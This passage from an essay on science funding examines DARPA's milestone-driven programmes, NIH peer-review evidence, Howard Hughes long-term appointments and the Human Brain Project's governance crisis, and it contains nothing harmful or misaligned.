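The plan came from Robert Kahn, who took over IPTO in 1979 determined to restore its funding for basic research. He believed that chips, multiprocessor computer designs and AI were all close to major advances. He drew a pyramid with shared facilities for researchers at the bottom, followed by microelectronics, computer architecture, AI software and, at the top, intelligent machines. Kahn wanted to develop the layers together so that each would be ready for the next, whereas agencies usually backed one problem after another or supported a whole field and hoped it would prosper.

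Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, promoted the plan by tying it to President Reagan's military build-up and to fears in Congress about Japan, which had started its own programme to build advanced computers. He also wanted results that the armed services would adopt. DARPA chose three demonstration projects to interest them: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a system to help the Navy manage battles, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a self-driving vehicle for the Army.

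These demonstrators were supposed to drive advances in the basic technology. The Army's vehicle, for example, had to interpret the scene ahead fast enough to steer. That required vision software, which in turn needed powerful computers built from better chips. Setting a date for the vehicle meant assuming dates for the chips, the computers and the software, which nobody yet knew how to write, so Strategic Computing had to schedule fundamental advances. The National Research Council contrasts this with the Apollo moon programme, which was mainly an engineering project with an established science to draw on.

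About 60% of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. But basic research did not shrink as it had under Heilmeier. DARPA's spending on basic AI research rose from about $22 million in 1984 to $44 million in 1987, then fell to $36 million in 1988. Total federal funding for AI grew from $106 million to $274 million over those four years. Because its budget was growing, DARPA could pay for the demonstrators without cutting basic research.

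Even so, the National Research Council reports that contractors had difficulty meeting the high-profile milestones of the major projects, sometimes because the AI did not work well enough and sometimes because they could not fit working AI into the larger system. Roland and Shiman title part of their chapter on the land vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". A public trial on a fixed date gives a contractor good reason to choose methods that will work on the day, even if a less reliable method would teach more. It also takes up time that engineers might otherwise spend on the underlying problem.

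The milestones were only partly to blame. Unrestricted grants would not have produced thinking machines by 1993 either, and some of the losses had commercial causes. Several firms had built expensive computers designed to run Lisp, a programming language popular in AI, and their market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved.

The parts of the programme that did best had more than one way to succeed. Stephen Squires, who rose from programme manager to its chief scientist, wanted to make computers many times faster by having many processors work at once. He backed a range of related designs and advanced in small steps, so that users could combine whichever parts suited their problem. If one design disappointed, others remained. The self-driving vehicle had no alternative if its vision software fell short.

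Roland and Shiman conclude that the connections between the layers failed and that the programme never reached machine intelligence, although it had some remarkable technical successes. Its managers dropped the weak parts and kept the strong ones under a new name, high-performance computing. They replaced the goal of an intelligent machine with "grand challenges" such as modelling the weather. Roland and Shiman also warn that some of the technologies would take years or decades to mature, so their 2002 verdict may undervalue the research. It is still a fair verdict on the plan, under which one office in Washington was supposed to see how a whole field fitted together and advance it on schedule.

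### The Tether years

Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, ended the freer approach of the 1990s. He aimed to "bridge the gap" between fundamental discoveries and military use, as Azoulay and colleagues put it, and used go/no-go milestones much more. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he also made many funding decisions depend on whether one of the armed services would set aside its own money to continue the work.

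Over the same period, the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers halved, while the agency's total budget stayed level. The computer scientists Edward Lazowska and David Patterson complained about the change in a 2005 article, which Azoulay and colleagues cite as one of the sources for the figure.

Go/no-go reviews could well have contributed to the halving. A defence contractor can move its engineers to another project, but a professor who takes on a doctoral student commits for several years, which is hard to do responsibly when the sponsor may withdraw after one. The long contracts of IPTO's early years had removed this problem. But Tether also changed what DARPA was trying to achieve, and a requirement for military co-funding would favour contractors even without reviews. The halving does not show how much each change mattered.

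His supporters can point out that a prototype is of little use to the military if no service will buy it, and that the country was at war for most of his term. Heilmeier had made a similar point in the 1970s when he mocked the agency as "NSF West", because he thought basic science was the NSF's job. The Good Science Project, whose essay defends flexibility in such agencies, says that neither the narrow nor the broad idea of military usefulness is right or wrong, and that directors often have to adapt. This is reasonable as long as another funder picks up the research DARPA drops, but if none does, that research stops.

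Milestones capture only part of what a programme manager does. Fuchs examined the rest through interviews for her 2010 study, *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*. One manager told her he became interested in making chips from a mixture of silicon and germanium after the founder of a small company showed him it was possible. Then Jason Woo, a researcher at the University of California at Los Angeles, brought him a chart with two data points showing how the material's electrical behaviour changed with the amount of germanium. The manager said two dots did not make a programme and asked for a third. Woo faxed it the next day and got a small starter grant.

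The manager also phoned an acquaintance at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave him about $2 million. Before any formal competition, the manager had found three groups working on the same idea and had money for two of them. A review panel could have judged Woo's proposal but would have had no reason to phone IBM.

In another of Fuchs's examples, a manager required whatever his teams developed to be compatible with the standard manufacturing process for silicon chips, because he did not want brilliant results that the rest of the industry could not use. This requirement shaped everything the teams did, but it did not include a delivery date.

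Fuchs argues that programme managers succeed less by picking winners than by staying in constant touch with researchers, noticing when several are moving in the same direction, and connecting them. They also set rival technologies against one another. Her evidence comes largely from people describing their own work, who are more likely to remember the contacts that led to something. Azoulay and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from a 2015 study by Colatat, which found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. This fits Fuchs's account, though DARPA may also have chosen people who were already inclined to work with new collaborators.

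### When targets helped

The project Heilmeier was proudest of was Have Blue, the first stealth aircraft. DARPA set out in the mid-1970s to build an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The team made the radar reflection as small as possible and accepted whatever flying performance was left. It planned to fly the aircraft within two years and borrowed existing technology wherever it could, including the flight controls from the F-16 fighter.

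In 2007, Heilmeier explained why the aircraft project had been easier to push forward than computer science. The aircraft rested on one fundamental principle and a willingness to give up performance for it. Computing still needed new inventions, he said, and those took longer. He wondered whether he should have spent more time on the agency's computing work.

His distinction explains a lot, but speech recognition does not fit it neatly. Researchers in 1971 had no established principle to build on, yet the target still worked. They had a number that measured what they wanted reasonably well, several teams trying different methods, and five years in which nobody shut them down for a poor result midway. They lacked an agreed test, which DARPA introduced in 1984.

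The land vehicle had no comparable number. Its sponsors wanted general machine vision, but the closest goal they could schedule was a demonstration of the vehicle before an audience. Contractors could improve the demonstration without making much progress on general machine vision. Tether's demand for military money caused a similar problem, because a service's willingness to pay is a better test of whether it wants a product soon than of whether the underlying research is sound. A programme manager with the freedom that Fuchs describes could allow for these problems, unlike one who had to end every project that missed its date.

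## Peer-reviewed grants at the NIH and long-term funding at Howard Hughes

A scientist with a standard NIH grant rarely faces anything like DARPA's go/no-go reviews. Experts judge her proposal before the work starts and judge her again when the money is about to run out, but mostly leave her to work in between. Critics say, often together, that the panels pick safe projects and that a few years is too short for ambitious work, but a funder could address either complaint without the other. Studies of NIH scores provide evidence about selection. The best source of evidence about time and freedom is the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which also uses expert reviewers to choose scientists but then gives them more room to fail.

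### How NIH judges an R01

Each R01 application goes to a study section, a panel of scientists from one field, and at least three members read it closely and write critiques. Since January 2025, reviewers have followed NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*. They give one score for the importance of the research, including how innovative it is, and another for rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9. They no longer score the investigator and the institution, and only say whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the project, because NIH wanted to reduce the influence of reputation. A presentation from the University of Kentucky mentions one reason for this concern, an NIH study of anonymised applications which suggested that a halo effect benefits white investigators.

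The reviewers also score overall impact, meaning the chance that the project will have a sustained and powerful influence on its field. They do not calculate this from the other scores. NIH tells them that an application need not be strong in every respect, and that if its feasibility is in doubt, they should consider whether the possible advance makes up for that. These instructions allow reviewers to support high-risk research, whether or not they do so in practice.

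The study section generally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. After the discussion, every member scores each of these applications, including members who were not assigned to it. NIH averages the scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 3 becomes 30. Because some study sections score more generously than others, NIH also gives R01 applications a percentile, which ranks each one against others the same study section recently reviewed. An application at the 5th percentile scored better than about 95% of them. Under the old paylines, an institute with a cutoff at the 10th percentile would normally have funded an application at the 8th and turned down one at the 12th.

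A researcher who wants to continue after the grant ends can apply for a renewal. Her application competes with everyone else's, and reviewers also consider what she achieved with the last grant. Renewals made up 44% of the R01s that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH does not automatically penalise a researcher whose project failed, but she competes against people with more results. Although NIH hardly manages its grants, the prospect of renewal can still affect what researchers are willing to try.

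Money for new grants has also become scarcer. In *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who reviews for NIH, puts the overall success rate at about 13% in the 2025 financial year, down from about 20%. The blogger blames this largely on NIH's decision to commit several years of a grant's money at once, which leaves less for other awards. NIH had been funding virtually every application ranked at about the 9th percentile or better, but in 2025 the cutoff tightened to the 4th. DrugMonkey also reports that study sections discussed only the top third of applications in the last three rounds, although NIH's notice gives half as the general rule. Staff could still fund undiscussed applications from the middle third.

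### Whether scores predict results

A panel that can fund one application in eight has to make finer distinctions than one that can fund one in three. In a 2015 study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested how well NIH's panels make such distinctions, and Goldstein and Kearney cite the study as finding value in peer review. Nintil, a blog that has reviewed the literature on grant review, starts its case for panels with this study because it had by far the largest sample.

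Li and Agha followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. For each one they counted the papers that acknowledged the grant within five years, the citations those papers received by 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps people produce papers. They compared grants that the same study section judged in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, degrees and institution, because a panel could otherwise appear to judge proposals well just by funding famous universities.

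Grants with worse scores produced less. A percentile score ten points worse, about one standard deviation, was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1% of their year. Among grants that the same study section had judged in the same year, adjusting for the applicant's record and background narrowed the gap only from about 9% to 7% for papers and from about 20% to 15% for citations. The panels apparently learned something from the proposals that a CV could not have told them.

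The scores were most informative at the top. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants at the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that this difference doubled the average number per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, scores made almost no difference to how many of these papers grants produced.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better. By then NIH could seldom afford to fund anything worse, so a panel's ability to tell a 5 from a 45 no longer mattered much. Within this narrower range, percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had been able to fund only half of these grants and had chosen them by score, a grant in the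 more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% under random selection. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

These papers conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly address different questions. Fang and colleagues fitted a line to their data that drops by 9.6 citations for each percentile point. At that rate, a grant at the 15th percentile would collect 96 fewer citations on average than one at the 5th, in a sample where the typical grant collected about 128. Some of this gap may come from changes in citation habits over time, which they could not adjust for, and Li and Agha's more careful comparison puts it at about 15%. An average difference of 15% is useful to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is little help in choosing between two applicants, because grants with the same score have very different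 results.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of the evidence, suggests that panels may be able to recognise the best 2% of proposals and the weakest ones, but not to rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where funders usually have to set the cutoff. It also suggests that panels may seem to succeed at the top because famous scientists attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's adjustments for earlier work should have removed much of this effect, though a list of past papers doesn't fully measure fame.

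Their data also contain a small test of officials' discretion. About 1% of the grants had percentiles worse than 50, so officials must have deliberately chosen to fund them despite their scores, and these grants earned more citations than their scores predicted. Nora Volkow, the director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, described a similar case in a webinar for researchers (NIH, 2026). A stimulus package had once let her institute fund applications just beyond its usual cut-off, and it later found no difference between these grants and those it had funded normally.

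Both results give some support to officials having more say, but neither shows that they should replace panels. Applications just above and just below a cut-off should be nearly the same in quality, so Volkow's comparison shows only that the ranking is imprecise there. Officials who make one exception in a hundred can also pick the cases they feel surest about. ARPA-E is a better place to study the effects of discretion, because its programme managers choose against the reviewers' scores far more often.

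None of these studies could follow the proposals that NIH rejected. Li and Agha thought it unlikely that panels were systematically rejecting the best work, because better scores were associated with more influential research among funded grants. That is reasonable, but the data exclude any rejected idea that would have founded a new field, as well as ideas that scientists never submitted because they expected a panel to dislike them.

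### How far reviewers agree

Average scores can predict results even when individual reviewers disagree badly, as NIH's do. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* describes a 2018 experiment in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 experienced NIH reviewers to judge 25 real applications between them. NIH had funded some of the applications straight away and others after a revision. The researchers found no agreement about which were better. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than scores for different applications.

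Panel discussion did not fix this in earlier results from the same project. Members of each panel persuaded one another, but different panels settled on different answers. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but between panels that had discussed the same applications it was -0.05, slightly worse than chance.

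A larger experiment gives some idea of how many reviewers NIH would need. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 people reading each one independently. They estimated that three reviewers per proposal gave a reliability of 0.2, meaning that roughly 20% of the variation in average scores came from the proposals and the rest from the choice of reviewers or chance.

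By a standard formula, if one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k - 1)r). Forscher and colleagues' figure for three reviewers implies that r is about 0.08. Twelve reviewers would raise the reliability to 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues regard as a reasonable minimum. Reaching 0.75, which many researchers treat as good, would take about 36. NIH receives tens of thousands of applications a year and could not find that many reviewers for each.

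Reviewers agreed most when scoring the investigator, possibly because they can count papers and grants. Such counts are easy to make consistently but provide little information about the proposal. NIH no longer collects a separate score for the investigator, so it has lost its most reliable score. The change may still have been right, since reviewers can agree on a bad measure, but the remaining scores are probably noisier.

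Both experiments used applications that NIH eventually funded, so they lacked the very poor ones on which all reviewers would have agreed. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing 134,991 reviews of a wider range of applications, 28,573 in total, to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 across the funders, which is much better than the American experiments suggest but still below 0.75. The Norwegian funders also use different forms and procedures, so the wider range of applications may not explain the whole difference.

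The Norwegian data also suggest that funders cannot solve the problem of disagreement between reviewers by recruiting better ones. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable tendencies. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues think most disagreement comes from ambiguity in particular applications and the ordinary inconsistency of human judgement.

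Findings like these do not obviously support the case for programme managers, though advocates often cite them. A manager who decides alone is also a single reader, so if single readers are unreliable, she is too. She may do better than a reviewer, who works from documents, because she has spent a year on the problem and can telephone the applicants, but the studies of disagreement do not test whether that extra knowledge helps. Their findings are a better argument for some form of lottery. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers should only identify the top 20% of applications, after which the agency could choose among those at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant schemes.

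### Whether panels avoid novel work

Even reviewers who agreed perfectly could still prefer dull research. When Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, looked for gaps in science funding, scientists told it in the vast majority of conversations that support for attempts at fundamental breakthroughs was very hard to find. Several people who used to run the system have complained publicly, including Harold Varmus, a former NIH director. He and his co-authors said falling success rates had made applicants, reviewers and funders think conservatively and in the short term. Volkow also said researchers had told her that study sections were reluctant to take risks. Her institute, she said, kept receiving high-scoring applications to do what it had already funded for years.

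Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested whether reviewers penalise novelty in a 2016 experiment, which Goldstein and Kearney cite as showing a systematic bias against it. They ran a real competition for research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned 15 of its 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, which produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by looking for subject keywords that had not appeared together in earlier papers. Highly novel proposals received lower scores.

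Because reviewers were assigned at random, organisers could not have steered the unusual proposals to the harshest ones. But the experiment did not follow the projects to see which succeeded, so it cannot show that the reviewers were wrong. They may have been right, since most new combinations of ideas are untried because they are not very useful. If a small minority of novel projects would have been very valuable, low average scores could be accurate and still lead a funder to reject the proposals it most wanted.

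Boudreau's team also found that reviewers were harder on proposals close to their own expertise. Specialists may see faults that others miss, or demand more of work they understand. Either way, a programme manager hired for her knowledge of a field might well be tougher on proposals in that field than an outsider.

The European Research Council (ERC) is a useful check because the European Union set it up to support ambitious research and its panels select on scientific excellence alone. Its grants typically last up to five years and leave researchers free to pursue their question. Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan (2022) examined applicants' earlier papers to see whether the panels favoured safe applicants. They counted a paper as novel if it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely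 to win a grant than those without. The penalty came mainly from the scheme for early-career researchers.

Their measure describes the applicant's past rather than the proposal, so it may miss a wild idea from a scientist who has been cautious until now. Novel applicants may also have had weaknesses that the data did not capture. Still, the result fits Boudreau's experiment. It is troubling that the penalty fell on young scientists, who have the fewest other ways to get money. An agency's panels can fail to select high-risk research even when the agency says it wants it.

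Li and Agha, by contrast, found that the best-scored NIH grants were the most likely to produce extremely influential papers. Both findings can be true. A well-designed study of a question that everyone already thinks important has a good chance of being highly cited. Panels may be good at recognising such projects but poor at recognising those whose importance is not yet obvious.

### The defence of panels

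Goldstein and Kearney note that many scientists defend peer review because it resists corruption and political influence. Citation counts do not measure this advantage. A reviewer who wants to reward a friend or block a rival has one vote in a study section and must defend it to colleagues who know the subject. At IPTO, by contrast, Licklider himself had to turn away his old employer. Panels can share biases, including a preference for well-known names, but members find it hard to steer money to one person without others noticing.

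Peer review gives grants less protection after the panels have finished their work. In WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026), Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NIH's genome institute until she resigned at the end of 2025, said that awards she had already signed were stopped because the health department, the White House or its budget office had flagged them as unacceptable. Through early July 2026, NIH was committing its money about 42 days later than its average for 2021 to 2024.

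Scores at least make interference easier to detect. If officials pass over an application at the 2nd percentile and fund one at the 30th, the applicant and the staff can see that the decision needs explaining. Under NIH's 2026 proposal to report only broad categories, neither would see the final score. A scientific society, AIBS (2026), has asked NIH to keep reporting it.

The research on accuracy partly supports NIH's proposal. Since panels can barely rank applications between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, it makes sense to stop treating the 9th as better than the 12th. But the top category would cover a quarter of applications, so one at the 1st percentile would look the same as one at the 24th, even though scores seem to be most informative among the best few per cent. A fourth category for the top 2% or 3% would keep most of the useful information in the scores.

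The officials who defend the change argue that averaging scores discards information. In the webinar, Jon Lorsch, NIH's deputy director for extramural research, gave the example of three reviewers who score an application 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, the panel may give it the same final score as an application that all three had scored 3. He is right that the disagreement matters, but an agency can report the spread of scores alongside the average.

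### Why exploration needs patience

How researchers use their funding depends partly on when the funder will judge them and what happens if they have failed. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching case for business students, describes exploring without a fixed plan as risky for any scientist in NIH's system and close to career suicide for one without tenure.

*Motivating Innovation*, a 2011 paper by the economist Gustavo Manso, models a worker who chooses in each of two periods between a familiar method, whose chance of success is known, and a new one, whose chance of success can be learned only by trying it. The new method looks worse at first. But if it works in the first period, it is probably better than the familiar one, and the worker can use it again in the second.

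A simple example, with numbers that are not Manso's, shows why this matters. Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time, while a new method has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. A scientist with funding for two terms can try the new method in the first, then use it again if it works or return to the familiar one if it fails.

| Method in the first term | Chance of success in the first term | Chance of success in the second term |
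|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 50% |
| New | 40% | 70% |

In 40% of cases the new method has already worked and will work again. In the other 60% she returns to the familiar method, which succeeds half the time and adds 30%, bringing the total to 70%. Over both terms she can expect 1.1 successes if she explores and 1.0 if she keeps to the familiar method, so a funder that cares about total results should want her to explore.

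Now suppose the funder lets her keep her laboratory after the first term only if she has succeeded. The familiar method gives her a 50% chance of renewal and the new one 40%, so she chooses the familiar one, although everyone would be better off on average if she explored. If the funder instead guarantees both terms and judges her at the end of the second, exploring gives her a 70% chance of a good verdict, compared with 50% for the familiar method, so she explores. Under the first rule, she would choose the familiar method even if the funder had selected her for her boldness.

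Even with the guarantee, the funder still has to care about results, because Manso's worker can also shirk, and paying people whatever happens would reward that too. His solution is to tolerate early failure and reward later success substantially. In some versions the best contract pays more for early failure followed by success than for success throughout, because an early failure suggests that the person did explore. He also finds that prompt feedback helps, because it lets researchers quickly abandon new methods that do not work. A funder can therefore check progress often without tying the money to the result. Heilmeier's exams and the annual speech tests both gave researchers feedback, but only the exams were designed as grounds for stopping.

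Long guarantees do not always produce more successes. If the chance that the new method is sound fell from 40% to 30%, exploring would produce 0.95 successes on average over the two terms, and the funder would do better to keep everyone on the familiar method. Long guarantees make most sense in fields where a new approach has a fair chance of working and researchers can reuse it once they find it.

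### Howard Hughes investigators and their NIH-funded peers

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested the idea in a 2011 paper on biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints researchers who stay at their own universities. At the time of the study, appointments lasted five years and were typically renewed at least once. Investigators could drop a line of work and start another without asking permission. If the institute did not renew an appointment, it reduced its support gradually so that the investigator had time to find other money.

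An R01 could also last five years, so the first term at Howard Hughes was not much longer. But after a disappointing term, an R01 holder had to submit a new plan to a panel and compete with fresh proposals, whereas a Howard Hughes investigator could expect a more forgiving first review, based on her work as a whole rather than on the aims of a particular project.

The researchers compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as Pew and Searle scholarships. They chose prizewinners rather than average NIH grantees because the institute picks people who are already doing extremely well, and the prizewinners had also passed a demanding expert review. They estimated how likely each scientist was to receive a Howard Hughes appointment, given his or her record up to that point, and gave more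 weight to prizewinners who closely resembled the appointees. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, rather than just how much it published, so that any constant difference in talent would cancel out.

Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than researchers expected based on the comparison group, and about 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published about 35% more papers that had fewer citations than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Their papers used newer keywords, and their subjects changed more after the appointment than those of the comparison group.

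The authors treat the flops as evidence that the institute had not merely chosen rising stars, who should have produced more hits and fewer failures. People who take larger risks produce more of both. This evidence is not very strong, because flops rose by about 35% while total output rose by 39%, so the proportion of papers that flopped hardly changed. The extra flops could come from writing more papers. The sharp rise in hits and the investigators' move to new subjects are better signs that they were doing something different.

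Selection could still explain part of the gains. The institute's reviewers read letters, interviewed candidates and heard about unpublished results, none of which the researchers could include in their estimates. If reviewers noticed that someone was about to make an important discovery, her output would have risen even without the appointment. Comparing changes in output rather than levels does not remove this problem, because the talent shows up only later. In an analysis of what predicted selection by Howard Hughes on the blog Nintil, being female seemed to matter about four times as much as publishing a lot. One of several possible reasons given there is that other funders overlook talented women. Whatever the reason, if the measurable parts of a scientist's record explain so little about the institute's choices, its reviewers were probably relying on things the researchers could not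 measure.

The appointment also brought generous funding, prestige and relief from writing grant applications. Any of these could raise a scientist's output without making her more adventurous. Prestige might attract better students, and more money would let her run several projects at once. The study measures the effect of the appointment as a whole, and Manso's model is one good explanation of why it worked.

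The comparison does not show that panels are bad at selection, because expert reviewers had approved both groups, and Howard Hughes chose its own investigators through expert review. If Howard Hughes gets its results by giving scientists freedom and time, a funder can get them without letting programme managers choose what to fund. If the results come from better selection, that is a point in favour of expert review that judges people on their careers rather than their proposals.

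Longer funding does not make review panels less cautious either. The ERC gives its winners time and freedom, but its panels still seem to pass over some of the most unconventional young applicants, who never get to use that freedom. Short grants and flawed review can also make each other worse. Manso's scheme depends on rewarding later success reliably, and a renewal panel with a reliability of 0.2 cannot do that when the agency funds one application in eight. A researcher who takes on a risky project and succeeds may still lose her laboratory because of unlucky scores, which gives her another reason to choose projects that will produce something by the deadline.

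A funder could run a fairly simple experiment to separate the effect of selecting talented scientists from the effect of funding them for longer. It could choose candidates whom its reviewers consider equally good, then use a lottery to give half of them ordinary grants and the other half grants with a guaranteed second term, paying everyone the same amount each year. Neither talent nor annual funding could then explain a later difference in how adventurous their work became.

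## The Human Brain Project: ten years of reviewed deliverables

A Howard Hughes investigator who won one renewal had about ten years of funding and was free to direct their own research. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in October 2013, was also due to run for ten years, but its scientists had to promise outputs in advance and show them to outside reviewers during the project. Expert reviewers also chose the project, so the case is slightly relevant to selection, but most of its evidence concerns control of the funded work.

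### How the project won its money

In July 2010 the European Commission, the EU's executive, invited proposals for "flagships", very large research programmes that it hoped would also strengthen European industry. *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One*, published by EPFL, the Swiss university that coordinated the project, reports that the Commission picked six pilots and in January 2013 announced two winners, which 25 experts had evaluated. The winners were the Human Brain Project and a programme on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. Each was expected to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

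Henry Markram, the EPFL neuroscientist who founded the project, said that within a decade it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells. Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) describes the target as tens of billions of neurons with tens of trillions of connections. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the Commission, quotes a more cautious aim from the grant proposal, which was to build shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Engineers can build infrastructure to a timetable, but nobody knew whether the emulation was possible, let alone by 2023.

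These 25 experts endorsed a plan that many neuroscientists considered far-fetched, although critics of peer review usually complain that panels avoid risk. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article reprinted from Nature, the Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Panels can evidently back a high-risk project when the competition requires one, but such a competition also rewards whoever promises most. The experts did not speak for the whole field, since many laboratories had refused to join at the start because they thought the approach was too narrow.

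The project ended with €607 million instead of its full billion, and €406 million of that money came from the EU. Pipa and colleagues describe the whole €607 million as EU money, which appears to be a mistake. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that EU funding was shrinking while the project's goals were widening, and that national agencies were reluctant to join as partners.

### Phases, deliverables and reviews

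An EU research contract normally lists milestones and deliverables, which are outputs the researchers must hand over by an agreed month. A deliverable may be software, a dataset or just a document, such as the Human Brain Project's report on its own ten years of work.

The opening "ramp-up" phase lasted two and a half years. Ebell (2016), then the project's executive director, reports that it cost €54 million and produced prototypes of six computing platforms. The platforms covered areas such as brain simulation and neurorobotics, which connects models of the brain to robot bodies.

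After that the Commission used two layers of contract. A framework partnership agreement set out the long-term commitment and each side's responsibilities until 2020, but provided no money. To get funding, the consortium had to propose the next stage of work in detail and win a specific grant. According to Swissinfo's *New deal confirms Human Brain Project funding*, continued support depended on evaluations of these proposals and successful independent reviews of the work.

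The project had four funding phases. The boundaries between them were somewhat like DARPA's go/no-go reviews, because the Commission could turn down the next proposal. But the Commission had no programme manager to redesign the work between reviews, and a three-person executive committee led by Markram ran the project day to day. Unlike a DARPA manager, Markram and his colleagues were performers themselves, so they competed for the project's money.

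### Whether protest or review forced the change

In spring 2014 it became clear that the executive committee meant to drop cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces perception, memory and thought. In June the project submitted a plan for its second round of funding that removed a subproject and 18 laboratories. Markram says there was a dispute over how to divide the money.

On 7 July, 154 neuroscientists sent the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They called the project too narrow, criticised its governance and asked for a searching review before any renewal. Failing that, they wanted the money moved into grants for individual investigators, perhaps through the European Research Council. They also threatened to boycott the project's "partnering projects", which were expected to be funded largely by national funders. These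 were worth about €50 million a year, as much as the EU's own contribution, so a boycott could have done real damage. More than 800 scientists eventually signed.

The Commission could fairly reply that its own process was already working, since it had scheduled a formal evaluation before the letter appeared. In Horizon 2020 Projects' *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism* (2014), Robert Madelin, the senior official responsible, said two weeks after the letter that independent experts were already studying the plan and should report in September. They later recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back, in line with the original proposal. Swissinfo explained that the project had to pass this evaluation before it could get money from the EU's next research budget.

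But by September the experts almost certainly knew about the letter. The deeper changes also came through a mediation that the project's board began that month. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist who had signed the letter, says it triggered the mediation. A committee of 27 scientists heard both sides and reported in March 2015. According to a later article in Scientific American, all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point.

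The mediators objected to the concentration of power in a few leading scientists, notably Markram. According to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015), they wanted the simulation split into smaller, better-defined computing problems. They also asked for fewer priorities, objectives the project could reach in the time it had, and open calls that would let outside groups compete for part of the budget.

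The board did not wait for them. It voted on 26 February to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe’s Human Brain Project* (2015), and a board of 22 members took over. Days later the Commission published its own panel's first annual review. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reports that the panel asked for simple, fair and transparent decisions, warned against creating unrealistic expectations, and gave the project until June to reform. The panel had put forward its main recommendations before the full report, so the board may have been acting on those as well.

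The protest probably forced the change, and the Commission's control of the next grant made the protest hard to ignore. The scheduled evaluation might have restored cognitive neuroscience without the letter, but it was much less likely to have removed the founder's committee. The timing also helped, because the EU had committed only the ramp-up money, leaving most of the budget open. The critics did not get everything they wanted, since the Commission kept the project going instead of moving its money into individual grants.

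### Changing course under a fixed agreement

In September 2015, more than a year after the letter, scientists were still waiting for details of the reforms. In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, Mainen said it was unclear whether the project would carry out the mediators' scientific recommendations. When the Commission eventually signed the framework agreement, it wrote the new governance and the role of cognitive neuroscience into terms that ran until 2020. By contrast, ARIA later redirected its Safeguarded AI programme within days.

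Bureaucracy was only partly to blame for the delay. The project had 112 member organisations by 2014, and the mediators were trying to settle a quarrel among scientists as well as choose a research plan. A programme manager could have restored the lost subproject much faster, but could also have cut it just as fast. The unpopular decision in this case came from a small group with a lot of power, and the slow process at least gave those who lost out time to object.

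Under the agreement, the project could still rewrite its goals at each new phase, and it did so several times. Pipa and colleagues praise this flexibility and think it helped the project keep up with fast-moving fields, though they concede that some outsiders saw a lack of focus. The management was also unstable. BioCentury's *Management tracks* (2018) reports that Ebell resigned that August, citing a change of university leadership and disagreements over governance and strategy.

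### From a simulated brain to shared infrastructure

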